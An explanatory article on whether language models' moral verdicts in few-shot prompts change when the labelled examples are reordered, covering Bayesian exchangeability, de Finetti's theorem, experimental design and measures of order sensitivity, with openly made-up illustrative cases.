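# Order effects and exchangeability violations when language models update on moral examples

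## Why the order of examples should not change the rule a learner infers

A large language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. To get a moral verdict from one, a user can write a few short descriptions of acts, label each "wrong" or "not wrong", and end with a new act that has no label. The model then supplies the missing label. Because a prompt is a sequence of text, the examples must appear in some order, but most users don't intend that order to mean anything. If changing only the order of the examples changes the verdict on the new act, the model shows an order effect.

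Take a made-up example, in which one model reads three cases about broken promises.

- Case A: a man skips a promised lunch with a friend to watch television, and the friend is upset. Verdict: wrong.
- Case B: a woman misses a promised lunch because she is taking an injured stranger to hospital, and her friend is upset. Verdict: not wrong.
- Case C: a man breaks a promise he made to a relative who has since died, and it hurts nobody. Verdict: wrong.

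In the new case, a woman promised her brother a lift to the airport but instead stays with a neighbor who is having a heart attack, and her brother is upset. The model answers "not wrong" when the examples come in the order A, C, B, and "wrong" when they come in the order B, A, C, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

No published study seems to have shuffled moral cases with verdicts and then checked which rule the model inferred. On other kinds of text, reordering the examples does change models' answers. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four review snippets marked positive or negative, in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on new snippets and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested newer, mostly small models on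 news topics, exam questions and maths problems, and found a smaller effect. Reordering a fixed set of examples changed accuracy with a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for swapping in a different set. For GPT-5 nano, reordering had a slightly larger effect than swapping.

### Learning from a few labeled cases

The technique is called few-shot prompting, a term Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used when they introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They put as many worked examples in the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unfinished example for the model to complete. The model's weights do not change, so whatever it learns, it learns from the prompt. This is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it met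 in training. The question also arises with moral cases, because the model has already read a great deal about promises in training.

A labeled case is a short description of an act together with its verdict (a "demonstration" in papers on few-shot prompting). The airport case is a query case, which has no label and which the model has to judge after reading the labeled ones. The induced rule is the general norm the learner has inferred. An experimenter can ask the model to state this rule or work it out from the model's verdicts on many query cases.

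*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) applied this set-up to moral questions. It compared ten ways of prompting four models from 2025, and its few-shot prompts held five labeled cases. On ETHICS, where models mark short descriptions of everyday acts as acceptable or unacceptable, the five cases raised DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement with the dataset's labels from 87.7% to 91.9%. GPT-4.1 rose only from 94.6% to 95.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got slightly worse. On longer dilemmas from Reddit, with five possible verdicts, Gemini rose from 35% to 47%. So labeled moral cases can shift verdicts a good deal, at least where the model does poorly without them. The sensitivity tests varied which labels the examples carried, along with role descriptions, value statements and reasoning cues, but they did not shuffle the examples, so the results don't measure the effect of order.

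### The promise-breaking example in full

To see what a coherent learner would do with cases A, B and C, suppose it considers just three rules.

- R1: breaking a promise is always wrong.
- R2: it is wrong unless it prevents serious harm.
- R3: it is wrong only if it hurts someone. (An upset friend counts as hurt.)

Before reading any examples, the learner gives each rule a prior probability of 1/3. It also assumes that each verdict has a 90% chance of following the true rule.

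Using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each rule's prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that label if the rule were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The likelihood is 0.9 for a label that fits the rule and 0.1 for one that clashes with it. The television watcher acted wrongly under all three rules, so case A multiplies every rule's probability by 0.9 and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Case B strongly favors R2, the only rule that excuses the trip to the hospital. Case C counts against R3, because the broken promise was labeled "wrong" even though it hurt nobody.

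| Rule | A: wrong | B: not wrong | C: wrong | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, always wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| R2, unless it prevents serious harm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.890 |
| R3, only if it hurts someone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The last column gives each rule's posterior, the probability the learner assigns it after all three cases. Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and each posterior is the rule's product divided by 0.819, the sum of the products. R2 ends up nine times as probable as R1 and 81 times as probable as R3.

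In the airport case, the woman's act is not wrong under R2 but is wrong under the other two rules. Again allowing for one label in ten being incorrect, the learner's predictive distribution for this query is 0.890 × 0.9 + 0.110 × 0.1, or about 0.81, for "not wrong" and 0.19 for "wrong". Adding a second query, about a broken promise that hurts nobody and prevents nothing, would be enough to tell all three rules apart, because R3 is the only rule under which breaking that promise is not wrong.

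Nothing in the calculation referred to order. In symbols, with P(A | R) standing for the probability that case A gets the label it got if rule R is true:

$$P(R \mid A, B, C) \;\propto\; P(R)\, P(A \mid R)\, P(B \mid R)\, P(C \mid R)$$

The right-hand side is a product, and a product is the same whichever way round its factors stand. A learner that takes the cases one at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next case, carries out the same multiplications in installments. It passes through different beliefs along the way and arrives at the same place. Here is the probability of R2 after each case, for all six orders:

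| Order | After one case | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| A, C, B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| B, A, C | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| B, C, A | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| C, A, B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| C, B, A | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In the middle columns, a learner that has seen A and B should lean further toward R2 than one that has seen A and C, because they have different evidence. Someone designing a test should therefore expect the same answer only from learners that have read the same full set.

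The argument rests on the assumption that, once the rule is fixed, the probability of a label depends only on its own case, not on its position or the neighboring cases. This assumption is implicit in the formula's separate factors. When it fails, as when a teacher deliberately moves from clear cases to exceptions, the order is itself evidence and a good learner should use it. Unequal priors or more reliable labels would change the posteriors, but the posteriors would still agree across all six orders.

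A learner that has the same three rules but forgets every case except the last will reach conclusions that depend on the order of the cases. If the last case is B, R2 has a probability of 0.82, and "not wrong" has a probability of 0.75 on the airport query. If it is C, those probabilities fall to 0.47 and 0.48, and the verdict changes to "wrong", as in the made-up example. Real models don't forget this completely, but *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found a similar effect with other text, where a prompt whose last example is labeled Negative can bias GPT-3 toward answering Negative.

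*Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, treats moral learning in people as Bayesian inference to explain how they come to draw fine moral distinctions. The explanation relies on the "size principle", which favors the narrowest rule that covers the examples seen. Applying this principle also means multiplying likelihoods, with one factor per example, so the order of the examples doesn't matter here either.

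### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

An experimenter can inspect the three-rule learner's rules and priors, but can observe only a language model's predictions. So it helps to restate order invariance as a property of the predictions alone.

A sequence of examples is exchangeable if it has the same probability in every order. When labeled cases are reordered, each case keeps its verdict, because giving case A's verdict to case B would create new data. The three-rule learner meets this condition. In the order A, B, C, it gives the actual labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.367 and 0.827 as they arrive, which multiply to 0.273. In the order C, B, A, the probabilities are 0.633, 0.479 and 0.90, which also multiply to 0.273.

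The idea goes back to a 1928 congress paper by Bruno de Finetti, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) put into English in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. De Finetti asked when the order of successes and failures can be attributed to chance. It can for coins, dice and draws from an urn, but not for one marksman's shots, because the marksman improves with practice and then tires, or for rainy days, which come in spells. He showed that when the order can be attributed to chance, expectations after r successes and s failures should depend only on r and s, not on their order. If every long-run success rate is equally likely at the start, the probability of another success is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

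The theorem that now carries de Finetti's name goes further. In words: if an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable, then it has exactly the probabilities it would have if someone had first drawn a hidden success rate at random and then generated every outcome independently at that rate. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

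$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 p^{\,s}(1-p)^{\,n-s}\, d\mu(p)$$

Each x is 1 or 0, s is the number of ones among the n outcomes, p is the hidden rate, and μ is the prior, which describes how likely each rate was at the outset. The outcomes enter the right-hand side only through their count, so their order does not affect the probability. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the result from yes-or-no outcomes to much more general ones. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies that general version to the input-label pairs of a few-shot prompt. The hidden quantity is then the task or, for moral cases, the rule. The promise-breaking example is a small instance in which the hidden quantity has three possible values. The probability of the labels is the average of the three products in the table, (0.081 + 0.729 + 0.009)/3 = 0.273.

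A learner is therefore Bayesian on an unordered sample exactly when its predictions are exchangeable. If it holds a prior over rules and treats the cases as independent given the rule, its predictions are exchangeable because the product of its likelihoods is the same in any order. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse, that a learner with exchangeable predictions behaves as though it held some prior over rules and updated it by Bayes' rule, whether or not anything inside it looks like a prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state the equivalence as an "if and only if" for in-context learning on independent examples. They base their tests on one of its consequences, the martingale property, which requires that predictions not drift on average as a model conditions on its own samples.

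Shuffling is a useful test because it doesn't require knowing a language model's prior over moral rules, which nobody knows. If the model's predictions change with the order of an unordered sample, it is not an exact Bayesian learner on that sample under any prior.

Passing an exchangeability test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that ignored the labeled cases and always answered "wrong" would be exchangeable. So would a learner that used de Finetti's counting formula and ignored what the cases describe. After two verdicts of "wrong" and one of "not wrong", that learner would give "wrong" a probability of 0.6 for the airport query. The three-rule learner, which is also coherent but uses the details of the hospital case, gives it 0.19.

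The theorem concerns infinite sequences and can fail for finite ones, such as prompts. For example, a prompt might hold two labeled cases, with the learner certain that exactly one is "wrong". Both orders of the two labels are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable. But no hidden rate of "wrong" can produce it, because ruling out two "wrong" verdicts requires a rate of 0 and ruling out two "not wrong" verdicts requires a rate of 1. Experimenters who balance their labels create something close to this. Lu and colleagues used balanced sets of four, and Li and colleagues put exactly two examples of each class in their classification prompts. A learner that detected the balance could infer the last label from the others. The theorem becomes a better approximation when the prompt is a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman derived tight bounds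 on the error in 1980, according to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025). The shuffling test remains valid for prompts of any length, since it uses only the step from Bayes' rule to order invariance, which doesn't require an infinite sequence.

Exchangeability is an assumption about how the data were generated, and exchangeable data do not guarantee that a network's predictions will be unaffected by order. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting conflict. The Bayesian prediction stays the same under any reordering that leaves the task intact, while a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, uses position information when it processes a sequence. A transformer therefore ignores order only if it has learned to do so.

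### Order of cases, of answer options and of questions

Papers on language models and morality mention "order" often, and they usually mean something other than the order of the labeled cases.

Many papers on order effects study the order of the answer options. A prompt may offer "should", "shouldn't" and "can't decide", and models tend to favor certain positions in the list. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) deals with this by running four dilemmas through all six arrangements of the three options, five times each, for 120 runs per language. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks which of two situations is morally worse and shows every pair in both orders. Option order shouldn't affect a moral judgment either, but these prompts contain no example verdicts to learn from. A model could be unaffected by option order and still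 infer a different rule from examples shown in the order A, C, B than from the same examples in the order B, A, C.

The order of questions raises a different issue from the order of examples. Psychologists have found that when people judge a series of moral scenarios, the earlier ones influence their judgments of the later ones. People carry forward their own answers, which may differ between the two orders, so the two sequences may not contain the same evidence. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shows why such details matter, using records of human choices unrelated to morality. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects, and earlier sets carried no information about the current one. The predictions of models fine-tuned on such records barely changed across 50 random reorderings of the earlier trials. In another experiment,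 each offer depended on the person's previous answer, and the same models were sensitive to order, as they should have been.

A single few-shot prompt can involve the order of the labeled cases at the top, the order of the permitted answers listed under each case, and the order of the query cases at the end. To isolate the effect of the order of the labeled cases, an experimenter has to keep the answer list fixed and put each query in a fresh prompt, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

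## Choosing moral cases and orderings so that order carries no information

A verdict that changes with the order of the labeled cases is a mistake only if that order is irrelevant, and the order of moral examples is sometimes relevant.

### When a coherent learner should attend to order

The norm may have changed between cases. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, criticized theories of belief change that always give priority to the newest report. They accept that this is right if the world can change between reports, but if it can't, the reports could just as well have arrived in any other order. In their example, someone comes home to phone messages from three friends, each describing the same party. Nobody should believe the third friend over the first just because that message came last. They add that historians may even give more weight to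 the older account of an ancient event because its writer was closer to it.

A teacher's choice of sequence is also informative, as when a parent starts with "lying to your friend was wrong" and leaves the exception, a surprise party, for last. Corrections depend on order too. "Actually, that one was fine" withdraws an earlier verdict, so a learner who gives both verdicts equal weight has misunderstood the correction. Later court precedents can likewise override earlier ones.

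When order carries information such as date or authority, an experimenter can often state that information in the cases instead. According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, belief revision depends on propositions keeping their truth value, even if the world changes. "Breaking a promise is wrong" might be true in a village in 1950 and false in 2020, but "in 1950 the village held that breaking a promise was wrong" stays true. Once each case includes its date, the cases can appear in any order. Authority can be handled similarly. Delgrande and colleagues attach a reliability level to each observation, so a high court's ruling would outrank a lower court's wherever it appeared. For settings where recency has nothing to do with reliability, Schwind and Konieczny's *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision* takes as an axiom that a sequence of changes must give the same result in any order.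 All of this work is logical theory, with no experiments on language models or moral cases.

### A norm that may have changed

Suppose a learner sees the same act twice, labeled "wrong" the first time and "not wrong" the second. As in the promise-breaking example, each label has a 90% chance of matching the true norm, but now the norm has a 30% chance of flipping between the two cases. The learner starts undecided.

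After the first label, it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9. Before reading the second, it allows for a flip, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The second label, "not wrong", has a probability of 0.1 if the current norm is "wrong" and 0.9 if it isn't, so

$$P(\text{wrong now}) = \frac{0.66 \times 0.1}{0.66 \times 0.1 + 0.34 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

In the reverse order the answer is 0.82. A learner who assumes a fixed norm gives 0.5 both times, because the two labels cancel. Other flip probabilities give these results:

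| Chance that the norm flips between cases | "Wrong", then "not wrong" | "Not wrong", then "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Even a one-in-twenty chance of a flip opens a gap of about 19 percentage points, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a bias toward recent cases. (The table gives the probability that the act is wrong at the time of the second case. If the norm could flip once more before the query, 0.18 and 0.82 would become 0.37 and 0.63.)

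People seem to make this kind of assumption when they shouldn't. Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, analyzed an experiment in which participants pressed buttons to tell a small "o" from a large "O". The stimuli came in random order, yet participants responded faster when a stimulus continued a run and slower when it broke a run. A Bayesian learner who assumes a fixed rate of repetition should mostly lose this habit as data accumulate. The participants kept it through the second half of the session, just as a learner who expects occasional unannounced changes in that rate would. Their order effects could therefore come from sound updating on a false assumption about the sequence.

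### The objection from ordered training text

A language model might be in the same position. Much of its training text has a meaningful order, because arguments build, stories move forward and corrections follow errors. It may therefore reasonably treat the order of examples as informative. If nothing in the prompt indicates that the cases were shuffled, its order effect is not clearly an error.

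Two experiments on synthetic data suggest that language models give later examples more weight than earlier ones. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models sequences of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a discount factor to each model's predictions. Each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by this factor, so at a factor of 1 every flip keeps its full weight. The factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. If those factors carried over to a prompt with six labeled cases, the first case would count about 53% as much as the last for the original model and 2% as much for the tuned one. For Mistral-7B, however, tuning raised the factor from 0.69 to 0.91. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian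 Filters*, also found factors below 1, using die rolls and normally distributed numbers.

But the data in both experiments changed halfway through, so a learner had good reason to discount the older half. The results don't establish that models forget when nothing changes.

Some evidence also suggests that reading from left to right doesn't by itself make a network sensitive to order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a network that reads its examples in sequence on synthetic classification problems with 20 examples each. The network's predictions barely changed across ten reorderings of the same examples, although its design doesn't guarantee this. This makes training data a plausible source of order effects in ordinary language models.

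The best reply to the objection is to tell the model about the shuffling. A prompt can begin: "We drew these cases at random from a larger set that one panel judged by one standard, and then shuffled them." A coherent learner that believes this should ignore the order, whatever it would otherwise have assumed. If the learner that thought the norm might flip is told that a coin toss decided which label came first, it can't tell which label is newer, so it averages 0.18 and 0.82 and answers 0.5 for either order.

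Running every order with and without the statement tests the objection. If the order effect mostly disappears when the statement is present, the model was probably treating order as evidence, and the original effect looks reasonable. If the effect persists, the model depends on order even after being told that order is irrelevant. A similar change of instructions helped people in a study of choice behavior by Green, Kersten and Schrater. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that participants' choices changed drastically for the better once they understood that the outcomes were independent.

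If the effect persists, the model may simply be making little use of such statements. Gupta and colleagues also told models how often a coin landed heads. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Tuned models did better, especially when the stated figure was close to 0% or 100%, but they still leaned toward heads. Showing models example flips worked much better than telling them the figure.

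The comparison needs two more versions of the prompt. One replaces the shuffle statement with a neutral sentence of the same length, because any added sentence might change the answers. The other states that the cases are in date order and that newer verdicts replace older ones. A model that gives the last cases more weight under the date statement and less under the shuffle statement is using the information in the prompt. If neither statement has any effect, the experimenter can still report an order effect but has learned little about the model's assumptions. Chlon and colleagues use a related control, in which the first example is deliberately the relevant one, but no published study seems to have tried this comparison on moral cases.

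### Choosing the cases

The easiest way to choose cases is to write down a few candidate rules and then look for query cases on which the rules disagree. Without such queries, a model could infer different rules from different orders of the examples, yet give identical verdicts.

A made-up set about a village bell has two labeled cases, "Mara rings the bell at noon with her cousin: not wrong" and "Oren rings the bell alone at midnight: wrong". At least three rules fit both cases, and two queries are enough to tell the rules apart.

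| Candidate rule | Query: ringing alone at noon | Query: ringing with a friend at midnight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ringing after dark is wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| Ringing alone is wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Only ringing alone after dark is wrong | not wrong | not wrong |

A learner with equal priors would find three rules equally probable after seeing this set, so even a weak order effect could decide which rule the model applies. Other sets should contain enough evidence to clearly favor one rule, because an experiment with only tied sets would exaggerate how much order matters in practice. An experiment with only clear sets could miss the effect.

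An invented norm like this one also removes prior moral knowledge as a confound. GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from the examples Thomas and colleagues gave it on ETHICS, and such a model can appear unaffected by order because it isn't relying on the examples. But a model may treat the bell-ringing norm as a logic puzzle, so the experiment should include familiar norms as well. Low-stakes norms, such as rules about borrowing umbrellas or saving seats, are a useful middle ground because the model is less likely to have a fixed answer.

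Some verdicts also change more easily than others, whatever the disturbance. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. When they reworded a dilemma or sampled a new answer, recommendations to deceive flipped much more often than recommendations to be honest. In a shuffling experiment, a drift back to the model's default answer could be mistaken for an effect of case order. To guard against this, an experimenter can first ask every query without any labeled cases, then choose queries so that "wrong" and "not wrong" are each the default answer for about half of them.

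Differences in severity are another possible confound. Yuan and colleagues note that people tend to judge a bad act as milder when it follows a worse one, but didn't check whether models do the same when dilemmas appear in a sequence or as few-shot examples. If one labeled case is a murder and the rest are broken lunch dates, moving the murder next to the query might change the verdict without changing the rule the model infers from the cases. Keeping the cases about equally serious avoids this.

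Balancing the labels helps prevent a model's preference for the more common label from being mistaken for a learned rule. This risk may be small with familiar cases. When Thomas and colleagues used only "acceptable" or only "unacceptable" examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy on ETHICS fell by about one percentage point, and its answers did not lean toward the label it had seen. The risk is probably greater with an invented norm, because the model has little besides the labels to rely on. But if every set is evenly split, the model can infer the last label from the earlier ones. Mixing evenly split sets with equal numbers of sets that lean each way addresses both problems.

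The cases should have similar lengths. Otherwise, moving a long case also changes how far the other cases are from the query, which mixes the effect of distance with the effect of order. The block of labeled cases should also stay in the same part of the prompt, because its location is a separate source of bias. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) studies that bias by moving the whole block while keeping its internal order fixed.

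Resemblance to the query is harder to control. The airport query is a lot like the hospital case, since in both a woman breaks a promise so she can help someone in a medical emergency. A model that copied the verdict of the most similar case would answer "not wrong" without inferring any rule. If it copied more readily when that case came last, it would also show an order effect. The experimenter can rate how similar each labeled case is to each query and make sure the closest one appears equally often in every position. Queries where the closest case and the best-supported rule give opposite verdicts also help.

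Small edits can solve several of these problems at once. Thomas and colleagues built 200 pairs of everyday acts that differ by a minimal change, and in half of the pairs the change reverses the verdict. In one pair, someone puts either shampoo or sugar in a woman's coffee. Replacing a labeled case with its counterpart from a pair with opposite verdicts reverses the label but keeps the length and subject nearly the same. An experimenter can then tell whether the last label or something else about the last case is influencing the model.

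### Choosing the orders

Three cases have 6 possible orders, four have 24, and five have 120. An experimenter can run all of these, so the results don't depend on which orders were chosen. Eight cases have 40,320 orders, so the experimenter has to sample. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), which reorders answer options, images and documents rather than moral cases, drew six random orders per item without repeats. It used the same orders for all 18 models, so that differences between models wouldn't reflect different orders, and fixed them before running any model, so that no one could pick orders after seeing the answers.

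Small random samples can leave one case near the end more often than the others. Rotating the sequence fixes this. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each case in each position once, which separates the effect of a case's position from the effect of its content. But B comes straight after A in three of the four, so the pairing of neighbors remains a confound. Running each order together with its reverse helps, because every case then has the same average position and every neighboring pair appears both ways round. For four cases, this set does everything at once:

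- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Across the orders, each case appears once in each position and once immediately after every other case. The last two orders are the reverses of the first two. If the experimenter assigns the letters to the cases at random, each order is also a fair shuffle, so the statement about shuffling remains true.

The experimenter should run the same orders on many sets of cases, because any one set may be unusual. Li and colleagues did this and found that how much order mattered, relative to the choice of examples, varied by model. For Gemma-3 27B, swapping the examples changed accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points and reordering them changed it by about 1.6, whereas the two effects were almost equal for several smaller models.

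Blocked sequences, which group all the "wrong" cases together and all the "not wrong" cases together, should be treated separately from mixed ones. A learner who thinks norms can change will see a block as evidence that one did. With the 90% reliability and 0.3 flip probability used earlier, if the same act is labeled "wrong, wrong, not wrong, not wrong", that sequence is about 8.3 times as probable under a changing norm as under a fixed one, compared with only about 3.6 times for "wrong, not wrong, wrong, not wrong". Comparing blocked and mixed sequences separates the effect of long runs of one label from the effect of individual positions.

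With four labels of each kind, only about 3% of random shuffles produce complete blocks, so the experimenter will usually have to build them deliberately. The shuffle statement would be false in those prompts. To keep it true, the experimenter can instead run many random orders and sort them afterwards by how often the label changes from one case to the next.

### When to ask for a verdict

The simplest procedure is to show the model all the labeled cases and then ask for one verdict. Asking after every case shows where the verdicts under two orders diverge, but in an ongoing conversation the model can see its earlier verdicts and may stick to them for consistency. Order effects in people also depend on when the experimenter asks.

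An experimenter can keep the model's earlier answers from influencing later ones by using a separate prompt for each stage: one with the first case and the query, another with the first two cases and the query, and so on. Gupta and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tracked their models' predictions in much the same way, giving the model the true outcomes so far and never its own earlier guesses. Comparing results from separate prompts with those from an ongoing conversation measures how much the model's own answers contribute. Only the final stage tests order invariance, because by then every order has supplied the full set of cases.

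## Shuffling the cases and measuring how far the answers move

In the permutation test, the experimenter presents a fixed set of labeled cases, such as A, B and C from the promise-breaking example, in many orders while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. For each order and each query case, the experimenter records the probability the model gives to each verdict. This is easy with many models because their next-word probabilities are available. The experimenter also runs every prompt at least twice, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary.

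The studies below used other text or synthetic data, and the moral examples are made up.

### Separating order from noise

Part of a model's variability comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that some models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature at all. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that noise in word probabilities was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise is therefore greatest on moral questions where the model's probabilities are in this middle range, and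 these are also the questions where a small change can reverse the verdict.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities of "not wrong" on the airport query:

| Order | First run | Second run | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| A, C, B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| B, A, C | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| B, C, A | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| C, A, B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

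The six averages have a variance of 0.0203. Runs of the same prompt have a variance of 0.0006, and averaging two runs halves that to 0.0003. Subtracting this noise leaves a variance of 0.0200 due to order, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 points between runs of the same prompt.

The experimenter can check how often chance alone would produce pairs of runs that agree this closely. If order made no difference, every way of dividing the twelve results into pairs would be equally likely. Of the 10,395 ways, only 11 (about one in a thousand) give a sum of squared differences within pairs as small as the one in the table.

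A second baseline is the effect of rewording the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, asked models to predict coin tosses, giving the same information in four wordings. The predicted probability of heads differed between two wordings by an average of about 3.5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. An order effect of 3 points could therefore be real but no larger than the effect of rewording the prompt.

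### Flip rate, standard deviation and total variation

The verdict flip rate is the share of query cases whose most probable verdict changes between orders. A user would notice such a change, but the rate counts a move in a verdict's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 as a flip and does not count a move from 0.95 to 0.55.

The flip rate also depends on how many orders the experimenter runs. Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 10% of all possible orders and "not wrong" in the rest. Two orders drawn at random disagree 18% of the time. The chance of at least one disagreement is 47% among six random orders and 92% among 24. *Maya a1* (2026) counts a flip whenever at least one reordering of the answer options changes the answer. By that measure, a decision model called Laya flipped on 25.8% of 951 questions. A flip rate for pairs of orders is easier to compare across studies. The same paper also shows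 why it helps to separate queries on which the model is nearly guessing. Laya flipped on 36.4% of questions in languages it handled poorly, compared with 19.7% in English.

The standard deviation of the verdict probability, used in the airport example, detects changes that don't reverse a verdict, but it understates changes near 0 and 1. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 is less than one percentage point, yet the odds fall tenfold. Using the standard deviation of the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), corrects this because on that scale the drop is as large as a move from 0.50 to 0.91. Neither standard deviation shows which positions in the prompt cause the change.

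Total variation distance compares all the verdict probabilities under two orders, P and Q:

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. With two possible verdicts, it is the size of the change in the probability of "wrong". With three, it also detects shifts between the other two verdicts. Suppose the probabilities of "wrong", "not wrong" and "it depends" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under one order and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 under another. The top verdict and the probability of "wrong" are unchanged, but the total variation distance is 0.2. However, the measure treats all verdicts as equally far apart. On a scale from "fine" to "terrible", a shift to the neighboring verdict counts as much as a shift to the opposite end.

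Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, used this distance to compare reordering with repetition, again for answer options. On a set of factual questions, reordering the options moved the probabilities of a system called Jev by 0.168 and changed 20% of its answers. To show how much of that movement could be noise, Joy also repeated identical requests, which moved the probabilities by at most 0.042.

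### When the model returns only text

If a provider doesn't report probabilities, the experimenter can sample many verdicts from the same prompt and use the share that are "not wrong" to estimate the probability p of that verdict. This estimate has a sampling error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of samples. When p is 0.6, 25 samples give an error of about 10 percentage points and 400 give about 2.4.

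Flip rates based on single samples are especially misleading. If the averages in the airport table were the true probabilities, two sampled verdicts would disagree about 48% of the time when they came from different orders and about 44% of the time when they came from the same order. Only the difference of four percentage points comes from order. This difference always equals twice the variance of the probability between orders, so an experimenter with enough sampled verdicts can recover the standard deviation from them alone.

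Asking the model to state a probability can measure something else, though it seems easier. Li, Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B records of 64 coin tosses with different shares of heads. When the model continued the sequence, its probability of heads rose by 0.74 for every rise of 1 in the recorded share. When it estimated how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, the estimated share rose by only 0.02. Judged by these estimates alone, the model would seem to have learned almost nothing from the tosses and to be unaffected by their order. Some larger models did much better, and the estimated share from Qwen3.8-27B rose by 0.97.

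### How steady accuracy hides changed verdicts

Most research on example order measures accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 queries right under one order. If another order makes ten of its right answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right, accuracy is still 80%, but 20 answers have changed. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* reports this kind of cancellation when the whole block of examples is moved. Putting the block after the question changed more than 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate.

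Lu and colleagues found differences in accuracy too large to cancel out, as with the review snippets described earlier. Good orders also didn't carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next smaller one. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. In most of the failing orders, one label dominated the model's answers. With moral cases, the equivalent would be a model that calls nearly everything "wrong" after reading the cases in an unlucky order.

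*Order Matters* has a more systematic design. For each task, Li and colleagues took ten sets of examples, put each set in ten random orders, and tested every combination on the same 500 questions. To measure sensitivity to order, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of each set, then averaged over the sets. To measure sensitivity to the choice of examples, they calculated the standard deviation across the ten sets for each order, then averaged over the orders. The results were 0.0197 for order and 0.0225 for choice of examples (rounded earlier to 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points). For GPT-5 nano, they were 0.0234 for order and 0.0198 for choice. On news topics, exam questions and the other classification tasks, the choice of examples mattered only about 9% more than their order. On maths problems, where models write out an answer, it mattered about 46% more.

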